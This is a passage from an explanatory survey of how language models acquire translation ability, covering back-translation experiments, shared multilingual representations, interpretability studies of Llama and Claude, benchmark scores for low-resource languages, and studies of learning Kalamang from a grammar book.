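| Fine-tuned on its own translations | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| After the first back-translation | 7.9 | 34.7 |
| After 40 more rounds | 30.5 | 39.1 |

The best version of the larger model learned from four million translations by GPT-3 and used additional monolingual text. It scored 42.1, compared with 32.6 for GPT-3 with 64 examples and 45.6 for the best dedicated system.

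Translation quality jumped after the first round of back-translation, and Han and colleagues infer that the models had already learned French but their translations had not reflected it. This is plausible for the larger model, but that round also trained the models on four million real French sentences, so part of the gain may be new learning. The smallest model could barely translate at the start, so it must have learned most of its translation ability from back-translation.

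The experiment shows that monolingual text and back-translation can turn a weak ability to translate, wherever it comes from, into a strong one. It can't show that a model can learn to translate from separate texts alone, because GPT-3's training text almost certainly contained English–French translations, as the researchers acknowledge.

### One network for both languages

In ordinary pretraining, a model trains on several languages with the same weights, but it doesn't have to translate a sentence and then recover the original. Wu, Conneau and colleagues studied what this achieves in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They trained small networks to fill in hidden words in English and one other language, then fine-tuned them on a task in English only and tested them in the other language. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows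 from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about 33% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| No shared vocabulary | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia for English, web text for the other language | 74.2 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| Separate embeddings and first three layers | 69.2 | 61.7 | 56.4 |
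| Separate embeddings and first six layers | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Words that look the same in many languages, such as "DNA" and "Paris", contributed little to transfer in experiments by Wu's team, although they had commonly been assumed to tie the languages together. When the team labelled every word with its language, so that the English "Paris" and the French "Paris" became unrelated tokens, scores fell by only about one point. Shared weights mattered much more. When each language had separate embeddings and separate weights in the first six of the network's eight layers, transfer to Russian and Chinese almost disappeared.

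The researchers suggest that a network can save capacity by representing text with the same meaning in the same way across languages. This is close to Balashov's idea of global learning. Networks trained separately on each language also had similar internal patterns, which a rotation could align fairly well, though the researchers needed translated sentences to calculate the rotation. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models* (2022) cites the finding about vocabulary as a reason to give each language its own list of tokens.

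This is harder to reconcile with the faint effect Fu and colleagues found, which disappeared once two languages no longer shared digits. But they measured how well a small model predicted a translation, whereas Wu's networks only had to classify sentences, which doesn't require writing in the other language. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, models trained without bilingual documents still placed matching sentences close together but translated badly. Shared weights can therefore explain why languages become connected inside a model, but they don't fully explain how it learns to translate.

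A more recent paper, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by Rishi Jha and colleagues, matches whole passages across different models without any paired examples. Each model turns a text into a single embedding, and the paper's method, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's through a shared space. In two of the model pairings tested, the converted embedding was closest to the correct text's embedding 99% and 95% of the time. A simpler matching method almost never found the correct text, although its average similarity to the correct embedding in the second pairing was 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87. Two sets of embeddings can therefore overlap well overall even when individual texts are mismatched.

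*mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations, the kind of map Conneau's team used for words. These results strengthen the case that different networks learn similar patterns. But they come from matching different models, and matching different languages may be harder.

### A theory of translation without parallel text

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues study when translation is possible without parallel data. They work with a project on sperm whale communication, for which no translations exist. In their theory, the learner has texts in the unknown language, a set of candidate translators and a measure $\rho$ of how plausible any text is in the known language, which a language model could supply. The learner chooses the translator whose output is most plausible overall.

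One of their examples uses three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so the repeated word "siarc" is "shark". "Eog" is then "salmon", and "bennog" is "herring".

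The theory's three main assumptions are that a correct translator is among the candidates, that this translator never gives two different texts the same translation, and that the plausibility measure never rules out a correct translation. The texts in the two languages don't have to cover the same topics in the same proportions, as long as the translations make sense.

The researchers then analyse two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a relation between two things, as in the Welsh example. With at least 99% probability, the share of wrongly translated sentences is at most of the order of

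$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha d} + \sqrt{\frac{r}{m}\log n}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of source sentences, $r$ and $n$ are the numbers of things that the source and target languages can name, $d$ is the average number of relations each thing has, and $\alpha$ measures how far the two languages agree about the facts. More text reduces only the second term in the brackets. The first term falls when the languages agree more or when each thing has more relations. Things with more relations are harder to confuse with one another, so a more complex language can be easier to translate.

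The other model assumes no structure in the source language. A random share $\alpha$ of all conceivable texts is nonsense in both languages, and a wrong translator gives itself away by producing some of it. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most

$$\frac{6}{\alpha}\,\max\!\left(\frac{1}{m}, \frac{16}{|T|}\right)\ln(600\,|\Theta|)$$

where $|T|$ is the number of texts in the source language before the nonsense is removed and $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate translators. In words, the learner needs more text if the translator is complicated or if little is nonsense in both languages. For a fixed $\alpha$, and a language with enough possible texts, the amount grows in the same way as when the learner has real translations. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that in some cases no method can do much better.

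These guarantees are loose. If a tenth of all texts is nonsense and the translator takes a million bits to describe, the formula requires about 420 million source texts to guarantee an error below 10%. Real translation networks have 100 million weights or more. The researchers tested the theory only on artificial languages, and in one test there were just nine words to match with ten. They say their models aren't meant to describe natural language accurately.

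The theory also shows that the most plausible translator is probably right, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to find that translator among an astronomical number of candidates. It doesn't cover next-token prediction either, because a model trained that way isn't given a set of translators or asked to choose the most plausible one. For language models, the theory therefore shows only that translation without parallel data is possible in principle.

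### Where the method fails

In practice, finding the right match is often difficult. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the method of Conneau's team on more languages and also tried a simple alternative that starts from words spelled identically in both languages. The table shows the percentage of English words translated correctly.

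| English into | No starting pairs | Identical words as starting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

A Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words also gave 0%, so the failure wasn't caused by Finnish having much less text than Spanish. Using identical words fixed all three failures, so the patterns must have been similar enough to be useful. The problem was the first guess, though even that succeeded in about one run in ten. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) also attributes 0% accuracy on pairs such as English and Japanese to a first guess that was too poor for the later steps to improve.

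The patterns are not identical, even for related languages. Søgaard and colleagues linked frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours and did the same with the Spanish translations. The two networks of links had the same structure in only one of ten samples. The method also did much worse when the two texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents.

Whole translation systems have the same weaknesses. The system Lample's team built in 2018 scored 27.2 from French into English but 16.6 from Russian. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, tested ten translation tasks and found that differences between the languages or between the subjects of the texts severely reduced quality. In all their experiments, systems trained on 50,000 sentence pairs beat the best systems trained on none.

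Lample's team had reported a more favourable result for Urdu. Their system scored 12.3 when translating into English, compared with 9.8 for one trained on 800,000 sentence pairs. But those pairs were noisy and came from different kinds of text than the test, so the comparison mostly shows that a system trained on bad parallel data can translate worse than one trained without any.

Learning from separate texts therefore works best for the languages where it benefits a general language model least. French suits the method because it is close to English and has plenty of text on the same subjects, but PaLM's training text also contained over a thousand times as many translations for French as for Gujarati. A model would benefit most from monolingual text in languages like Gujarati, but Kim and colleagues found that the conditions under which the method fails are common among low-resource languages.

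## What happens inside a model when it translates?

The experiments described so far changed the training text and measured how well a model translated afterwards. Researchers can also examine a trained model's computation while it translates. The model might have learned a separate method for each pair of languages, or it might translate through a common representation of meaning, known as an interlingua, as Balashov's idea of global learning suggests. An interlingua would leave much less to learn. With 24 languages there are 552 directions of translation (24 × 23), but a model with an interlingua would need to learn only how to convert each language into the interlingua and back, which makes 48 conversions.

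Most of the evidence favours a shared representation, but it is less clear whether a model can learn to translate through one without having seen translations.

### How researchers look inside a transformer

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to that list:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

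Here the hidden state $h_i^{(j)}$ is the list for the token at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation in that layer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another, for example from the word "fleur" to the place where its translation should appear. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

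The logit lens applies this last step to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there, so researchers can see which word each state most resembles. Activation patching copies a hidden state, or the output of one attention head, from one run of the model into another. If the second run's output changes, the copied numbers must have contained something the model uses. The logit lens can't show this, because a state may resemble a word without the later layers using that resemblance.

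### Does Llama translate through English?

About 90% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2 was English, and only 0.13% was Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens to test whether the model passes through English on the way to another language. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. Llama correctly answered "花", but the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers.

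The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers. In the first 40, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, it usually gave the English word a high probability, and the Chinese word became more likely than the English one only in the last ten layers. The English word also appeared before the Chinese one when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, a task that involves no translation.

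Wendler and colleagues are cautious about concluding that Llama translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because the logit lens detects only the part of a hidden state that points towards output tokens. By their measure, the states in the middle layers were only about a fifth as closely aligned with the output tokens as those tokens are with one another, so the lens did not detect most of what the states contained. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, "flower" appears because it is the nearest word to the concept, and the model never forms an English translation.

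If English were essential to this process, a model trained without English should lack the shared middle layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with the share of English ranging from 90% to 20%. They trained another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke down each model's computation into features, which are patterns of activity that recur in similar contexts, and scored each feature with the entropy measure that Shao and colleagues used for documents. A feature scores higher the more evenly the languages share it.

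In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. English is therefore not necessary for a shared representation in the middle layers, even if training mostly on English text moves that representation closer to English. The pattern did not appear in four-layer models. Four layers may be too few, but those models were also trained on different text, a collection of simple stories.

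The later layers seem to determine the output language. When Harrasse and colleagues suppressed a few features for one language in those layers and activated those for another, the model's output switched to the second language. The first few layers had extra work with Arabic because the tokenizer often cut words into small fragments, which these layers had to reassemble before the model could do much with the words' meaning.

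### Separating a concept from its language

Patching provides stronger evidence, because it shows how the model uses its hidden states. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on two prompts. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. At a chosen layer, they replaced the last hidden state of the lemon prompt with that of the book prompt. The model's answer depended on the layer:

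| Layer of the replacement | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The middle row shows that by layer 12, the copied state carried the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The model therefore translated "lemon" into Italian, which its own prompt did not mention. Language and concept thus enter the final state separately. Language came first here, but this is not a general rule, since Dumas and colleagues mention research on recalling facts in which the concept came first.

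This result still allows for two mechanisms. The model may represent the concept independently of its language, or it may have a German version of "book" and a learned route from German to Italian. To distinguish them, the researchers averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in five source languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then averaging leaves the concept untouched:

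$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the versions in different languages had nothing in common, their average would be a muddle and of little use in translating from German.

When the researchers inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt, the model translated the concept better than it did with a state from a single language. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the mixture of languages must have helped. A likely reason is that averaging across languages resolves ambiguities in individual words. The German "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, but the Dutch "kasteel" can only mean a castle. Five other models also translated better from the average, and Llama could write a good dictionary definition from it.

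The experiment makes entirely separate versions of each concept very unlikely. But it doesn't prove that concept and language separate as cleanly as the equation assumes, because an average of merely similar states might work too. The test also covered only about 40 simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't try words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in most languages.

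A much larger commercial model seems to work similarly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. These features activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

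This supports Balashov's expectation that larger models rely more on shared structure, and it could help explain why the larger PaLM model lost so little when Briakou and colleagues removed translations from the training data. But it comes from comparing two models whose training text may have differed. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

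### Predicting translation scores from single languages

The evidence so far concerns single words. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether models translate whole sentences through a shared representation. They tested three predictions, mainly on Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 models with 8 billion weights each.

If a model translates this way, its score from language $S$ into language $T$ should depend on how well it understands $S$ and how well it writes $T$. The particular combination should make little difference. The researchers first tried to predict BLEU scores from tests that involve only one language at a time:

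$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T$$

where $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's test scores in the two languages. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge worked best. It explained 74% of the variance in BLEU for Llama and 51% for Aya, whereas a grammar test explained 29% and 24%. The researchers then added the product $l_S \cdot l_T$ as an interaction term, to allow for effects of the combination. The share explained hardly moved, rising from 73.9% to 74.1% for Llama and not at all for Aya.

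Brinton and colleagues take this as evidence against methods specific to a language pair, but the interaction term could not have detected most such methods, because it is only the product of the two test scores. If a model scores equally well in Portuguese and Polish, the formula must predict the same BLEU score from Spanish into both, with or without the interaction term, even if the model has a special shortcut between Spanish and Portuguese. The term can only show whether being good at both languages in a pair helps more than the two separate effects would suggest.

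Another of their calculations is much better evidence. It gives every language its own effect as a source and its own effect as a target, without using any test scores:

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_S$ is the amount by which scores rise or fall when $S$ is the source, and $\beta_T$ is the corresponding amount when $T$ is the target. These effects explained 93% of the variance for Llama and 88% for Aya. A special affinity between Spanish and Portuguese would raise their score above what their separate effects predict. All such affinities, together with random noise, account for the remaining 7% and 12%.

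Particular language pairs are therefore unlikely to have large effects, but a model without an interlingua could produce much the same pattern. A model that learned each direction separately would probably learn best between well-represented languages, which also had the most translations in PaLM's training text. Translating everything through English would also make scores depend on each language separately.

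Part of the 93% may also come from BLEU. Llama's average scores varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages, and Aya's 3.9 times as much. Writing a language may be harder than understanding it, but BLEU also tends to penalize target languages with many word endings more heavily, whatever the source.

### The same attention heads in every direction

The second prediction concerns the model's parts. If all the languages share a representation, the same attention heads should matter whichever two languages are involved. Brinton and colleagues took a correct translation $r$ and compared its probability after the matching source sentence with its probability after an unrelated one:

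$$M = \log P(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log P(r \mid \text{unrelated source})$$

A large $M$ means that the model's preference for $r$ comes from the content of the source sentence, not just from $r$'s fluency. The researchers then estimated how much each head contributes to $M$. Patching every head in turn would have taken too long, so they approximated the contributions using gradients, which measure how sensitive $M$ is to a small change in a head's output. They did this for all 56 translation directions between eight languages: English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew.

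In Llama, the most important heads were all in layers 13 and 14, a little before the middle of the network. Nine of the top ten ranked among the 30 most important heads in all 56 directions, and the tenth did so in 55. Aya's top heads were nearly as universal. This would be hard to explain if the model had a separate method for each language pair, such as Turkish to Hindi. However, the researchers looked only at the last token of the prompt, just before the translation begins, so they could have missed pair-specific methods that operate on the source words.

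The results are mixed for another part of the hypothesis, that models translate largely by reusing what they learned for ordinary text. The researchers disabled ten of the top translation heads by replacing their output with its average. BLEU fell by roughly twice as much as when they disabled ten random heads in the same layers. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the knowledge test also fell by more than with random heads. But on the grammar test, disabling the translation heads did about as much harm as disabling random ones, and slightly less for Aya.

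The top heads also had much less effect when the model only had to repeat a sentence in the same language. Llama's most important head had an average effect of 1.08 in translation and 0.14 in repetition. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model can copy a sentence token by token, so repetition may not involve meaning. But the evidence that different language pairs share these heads is much stronger than the evidence that translation shares them with other tasks. Brinton and colleagues expect that models also have some mechanisms used only for translation.

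### Learning Xhosa without translations

The last prediction, which has the most practical value, is that a model that already has a shared representation should get better at translating a language just by getting better at the language. The researchers tested this with Xhosa, a South African language with little text online. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 on 100 million tokens of ordinary text, 80% of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German. They fine-tuned another copy on the same amount of text, made up of Xhosa and English sentences paired as translations. They repeated both experiments with Tiny Aya, a model with 3 billion weights. The table gives BLEU scores.

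| Model | Fine-tuning | Xhosa to English | English to Xhosa | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | none | 16.84 | 1.39 | 43.27 |
| Llama 3.1 | ordinary text | 24.81 | 2.49 | 42.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | translations | 24.88 | 4.25 | 38.87 |
| Tiny Aya | none | 23.46 | 2.47 | 40.70 |
| Tiny Aya | ordinary text | 26.64 | 4.00 | 40.26 |
| Tiny Aya | translations | 27.80 | 3.79 | 38.11 |

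For translation from Xhosa into English, ordinary text gave Llama 99% of the improvement that translations did, and Tiny Aya 73%. This fits the hypothesis well, since the models could already write English and translate, and mainly needed to understand Xhosa better.

The comparison favors ordinary text, though, because only the ordinary text included French and German, to stop the models forgetting what they knew. The copy of Llama trained on translations lost more than 4 points from French into English, so that training evidently did some harm as well as good. In a similar experiment with Thai, fine-tuning on translations lowered Llama's score from English into Thai from 15.21 to 10.31, while ordinary text left it unchanged. Training on better translation data, or a better mixture, might have produced higher scores for ordinary text to match. The Xhosa text may also have contained incidental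 translations.

Neither kind of training achieved much in the other direction, from English into Xhosa. All the scores stayed below 5, which means the models could still barely write Xhosa. A shared representation helps little if the model can't turn it into Xhosa sentences, and 100 million tokens were apparently not enough to teach either model to do that.

### How the ability forms during training

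These experiments used finished models. To see how the ability develops, Körner and colleagues saved their 1.7-billion-weight model after every 185 million tokens of training, 200 times in all. They had each saved version translate single words between nine languages, with five examples in the prompt, and found that the model learned to copy before it learned to translate.

By 9.5 billion tokens of training, the model could repeat a word correctly 94% of the time when that was the task. When asked to translate, it mostly copied as well. Copying peaked at 56% of its answers, which repeated either the source word or an example in the prompt. This sometimes works, since "ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, but only 4.4% of the word pairs in the test were identical. The model can also go wrong by copying only the start of a word. When asked for the French for "irrtümlich", German for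 "mistaken", it copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as "irréparable".

After around 11 billion tokens of training, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, such as any pair from Chinese and German. Copying can't produce these translations. Such pairs made up 77% of the test, and as the model learned more of them, wrong copies became rarer. Accuracy was 32.1% when training ended at 37 billion tokens, which is early by commercial standards. EuroLLM, a model of similar size trained on about 100 times as much text, scored 61.1% on the same test.

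To find out when the shared representation formed, the researchers replaced the middle layers of the final model, numbers 10 to 15, with those from an earlier copy. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. The unmodified model from the same point was still clearly worse. So the middle layers were nearly ready well before the outer layers could make full use of them.

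Körner and colleagues estimate that the share of incidental parallel sentences in the training text ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. They also checked whether the model learned a word pair sooner if the two words had often appeared within 150 characters of each other. The frequency of these co-occurrences, together with the frequency of each word, explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a pair correctly.

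That seems to count against the idea that models learn from hidden translations, but the measure is noisy. The model translated 57.8% of the pairs correctly at some point, far more than it could translate at the end, so many first successes were probably luck. The calculation also left out the pairs that the model never got right, and a lack of translations in the training text could be one reason it failed on them.

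### What translations in the training text contribute

These findings seem to conflict with the removal experiments. Shao and colleagues' models lost more than half their translation ability without bilingual documents, yet Llama improved almost as much from ordinary Xhosa text as from translations. Both results can be right if a model needs translations to build the shared representation but needs them much less once it exists. Brinton and colleagues' hypothesis is about how a fully trained model translates, and they say that translations may be necessary during pretraining.

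Some results from Huang and colleagues support this. Training only on documents joined to their translations made models better at using information across languages, but did not consistently improve their general understanding of language. Models trained first on joined documents and then on separate ones improved at both, compared with models trained only on separate documents. Translations appear to be most useful early in training, for connecting the languages, after which models can learn more from ordinary text.

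A model can form a representation shared between languages with few or no translations in its training text. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion weights each on English and Finnish, two very different languages. Paired translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. In the middle layers, the hidden states for English sentences and their Finnish translations were about equally well correlated in all four models. The pairs may have helped the shared representation form faster early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of neurons that respond to only one language.

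To keep the subject matter constant, 5% of every model's text came from the same collections of translated sentences, so even the model without pairs was probably trained on many of those sentences separately. Its web text may also have contained incidental translations.

An even stricter test used models that had each been trained on a single language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) found that one rotation could align the hidden states of two such models, much as a rotation aligns word embeddings. Copying a rotated state from an English model into a German one that was completing a sentence about a capital city made the German model switch to the English model's answer in most cases. Calculating the rotation required translated sentences, but the models had developed compatible representations without them.

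It therefore seems more likely that a model learns much of the shared representation from ordinary text, and that translations mainly teach it to use that representation. That would explain why Shao and colleagues' models could match sentences across languages without bilingual documents but translated badly. It would also explain why the middle layers of Körner and colleagues' model were nearly ready before the rest of the network could use them to translate. Llama had no such difficulty with Xhosa, because it had already learned to translate other languages.

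A direct test would be to repeat the Xhosa experiment with a model whose pretraining text contained as few translations as possible. If the model needs translations to learn how to use the shared representation, more Xhosa text should improve its understanding of Xhosa but do little for its translations. If its translations improved as much as Llama's did, translations in the pretraining text would matter less than the removal experiments suggest.

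## Where does translation ability run out?

More Xhosa text helped Llama understand Xhosa, but it could still barely write the language. In languages with little text online, models often fail at writing before they fail at understanding. Even in languages with plenty of text, they have trouble with idioms and puns.

### Languages with less text

The human scores from WMT25 show that models translate smaller languages unevenly. The table gives the scores for three general models and the human translation.

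| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | not judged | 7.7 |

Different people judged each language, so the safest comparison is between a model and the human translation in the same row. Claude 4 scored 5 points below the human translation in Czech, 30 in Estonian and 40 in Icelandic. Smaller models' scores dropped even more steeply. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights scored 74.8 for Serbian but 16.5 for Icelandic.

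Bhojpuri is an exception to the pattern. Tens of millions of people in India and Nepal speak it, but it has little text online. It is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, which probably lets a model reuse much of what it learned from Hindi. Not every system could do this. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which shared first place for Italian, scored 1.7 for Bhojpuri.

The Maasai scores mean little, since even the human translation scored below 10. Kocmi and colleagues made a more telling observation, that systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. Many Maasai people speak Swahili, but the two languages belong to different families.

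Translation ability extends much further in newer models. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) tested them on FLORES, pairing English with 33 languages and then with 64 others that have less text. A third test paired Mandarin Chinese with Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. Two language models scored each translation from 0 to 100 against a reference. All the models in the table reasoned before they answered.

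| Model | 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages | Mandarin and five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.9 | 90.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89.1 | 69.8 | 32.8 |

The three large commercial models did almost as well in the 64 languages as in the 33, while the smallest model in the table lost 19 points. The best models can now score well on this test even in languages without a large presence on the web.

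However, the scores may be too high. One of the two judges was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also came first among the translators in the 64 languages. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS judged the same translations, Claude Opus 5.5 came first. GPT-OSS also gave GPT-6.1 Sol only 71.8 in the Mandarin test, 20 points less than the other judges did. Tencent compared its judges with professional annotators only on translations between Chinese and English, so the comparison doesn't show how well they assess Uyghur. FLORES sentences are also fairly easy and have been public for years.

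WMT26 added translation from English into Ladin and Ligurian, two Romance languages of northern Italy, and into Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Norway, Sweden and Finland. Tencent omitted these three pairs from its own comparison on the WMT26 texts, so the 89.5 it reports for GPT-6.1 Sol covers only the other 20 pairs. The three languages are also not among the 50 that Cohere trained North Small Translate to handle.

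Scores for such languages are also hard to compare. *Translation or Recitation?*, by Chen, He and colleagues, points out that a good result for one very small language may come from a better method or merely from how someone collected the test data. The paper proposes four measures to put a score in context, including how much of the language was in a model's pretraining data and how varied the collected texts are.

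### Why writing fails before reading

Suppose a model has to translate a Xhosa sentence $x$ into English. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an English sentence $e$ is the right translation is

$$P(e \mid x) \propto P(e)\, P(x \mid e)$$

The first factor is how plausible $e$ is as an English sentence, which a model can learn from English text alone. The second is how well $e$ accounts for the Xhosa. If the model recognises only the words for "doctor", "child" and "fever", its knowledge of English and of the world greatly narrows the possible translations.

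In the other direction, the formula becomes

$$P(x \mid e) \propto P(x)\, P(e \mid x)$$

Now the first factor is how plausible $x$ is as a Xhosa sentence, and knowing English helps little with that. The model has to choose every word and every ending. If it gets each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-word sentence will be entirely correct only 36% of the time, whereas a reader who understands 95% of the words will usually follow the sentence. Language models don't calculate these factors separately, but they need the same information.

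Earlier results fit this account. GPT-3 translated much better from Romanian into English than from English into Romanian, and Llama showed the same pattern with Xhosa. BLEU is biased against languages with many word endings, which may explain part of the gap, but Llama's score of 2.5 for English into Xhosa is too low for this to be the main reason.

Few human judgements compare translation into and out of low-resource languages. All the WMT25 pairs with low-resource languages translated from English, so the judges did not assess how well the same models translate from Icelandic or Maasai. The scores in *Hy-MT3* average both directions, so good translations into English could mask weak translations into low-resource languages.

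### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

If a language has almost no text online, a model might still learn it from a book. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models had to rely on several hundred pages by field linguists, mostly a grammar, plus a word list and a small set of translated sentences. One person learned Kalamang from the same material and took the same test. The table gives chrF scores.

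| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who studied the same material | 51.6 | 57.0 |

The model scored 7 points below the human learner when translating into English and 11 points below when translating into Kalamang, so its disadvantage was greater when it had to write the new language. The comparison is useful but includes only one learner, and someone else might have done better or worse with the same book.

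The models of 2023 could process only a limited amount of text at once, but a year later Google's Gemini 1.5 could fit the whole grammar in its prompt. *Gemini 1.5* (Gemini Team, 2024) reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. Many readers took this as a sign that a model could study a grammar and apply its rules, much as a linguist would.

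Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) questioned that reading in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* A grammar book contains both explanations and many translated example sentences, so they gave models each part separately. Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which do appear in models' training data. They also fine-tuned a small dedicated translation system on the Kalamang examples, and it did about as well as a large language model given the book.

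Aycock and colleagues also asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and to label the parts of words with their meanings. A summary of the language's grammatical features did help with these tasks. So a model can make some use of a description of a language without being able to use it to translate better.

The two papers are compatible. Tanzer and colleagues can conclude that a model can translate Kalamang even though the language was nearly absent from its training data, so the ability doesn't come from hidden translations on the web. But the prompt included translations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can translate a language without being given any. Aycock and colleagues can conclude that the models they tested learned mainly from examples. Their results don't show that explanations are useless to a human learner, because the person in the original experiment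 had the whole book and was never tested with the examples alone. For people who document endangered languages and want machine translation, the practical advice is to collect translated sentences first.

A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), applies reinforcement learning to the same problem. Its prompts include the closest dictionary entries for the words in a sentence, translated sentences with similar words, and passages from a grammar. They also include instructions to reason about the language step by step before translating. This training could teach a model to apply grammatical rules, or only to copy more skilfully from the examples. Testing the trained model without the grammar passages would help distinguish between the two.

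Linguistics puzzles are a purer test of working out rules. In Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, models had to solve problems from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The problems cover Koryak, Hadza, Komnzo, Dâw and Yanyuwa, all little-known languages. In one, models see Hadza phrases with their English meanings, such as "chutisa zzokwanako" for "the giraffe's neck", and must translate "the male impalas' horns" into Hadza. Each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so missing data can't explain a wrong answer.

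The organisers concluded that the models of 2025 still had difficulty with reasoning. These puzzles are not directly comparable to Kalamang, though, because they contain a few carefully chosen phrases, while a grammar runs to hundreds of pages.

### Idioms, puns and cultural references

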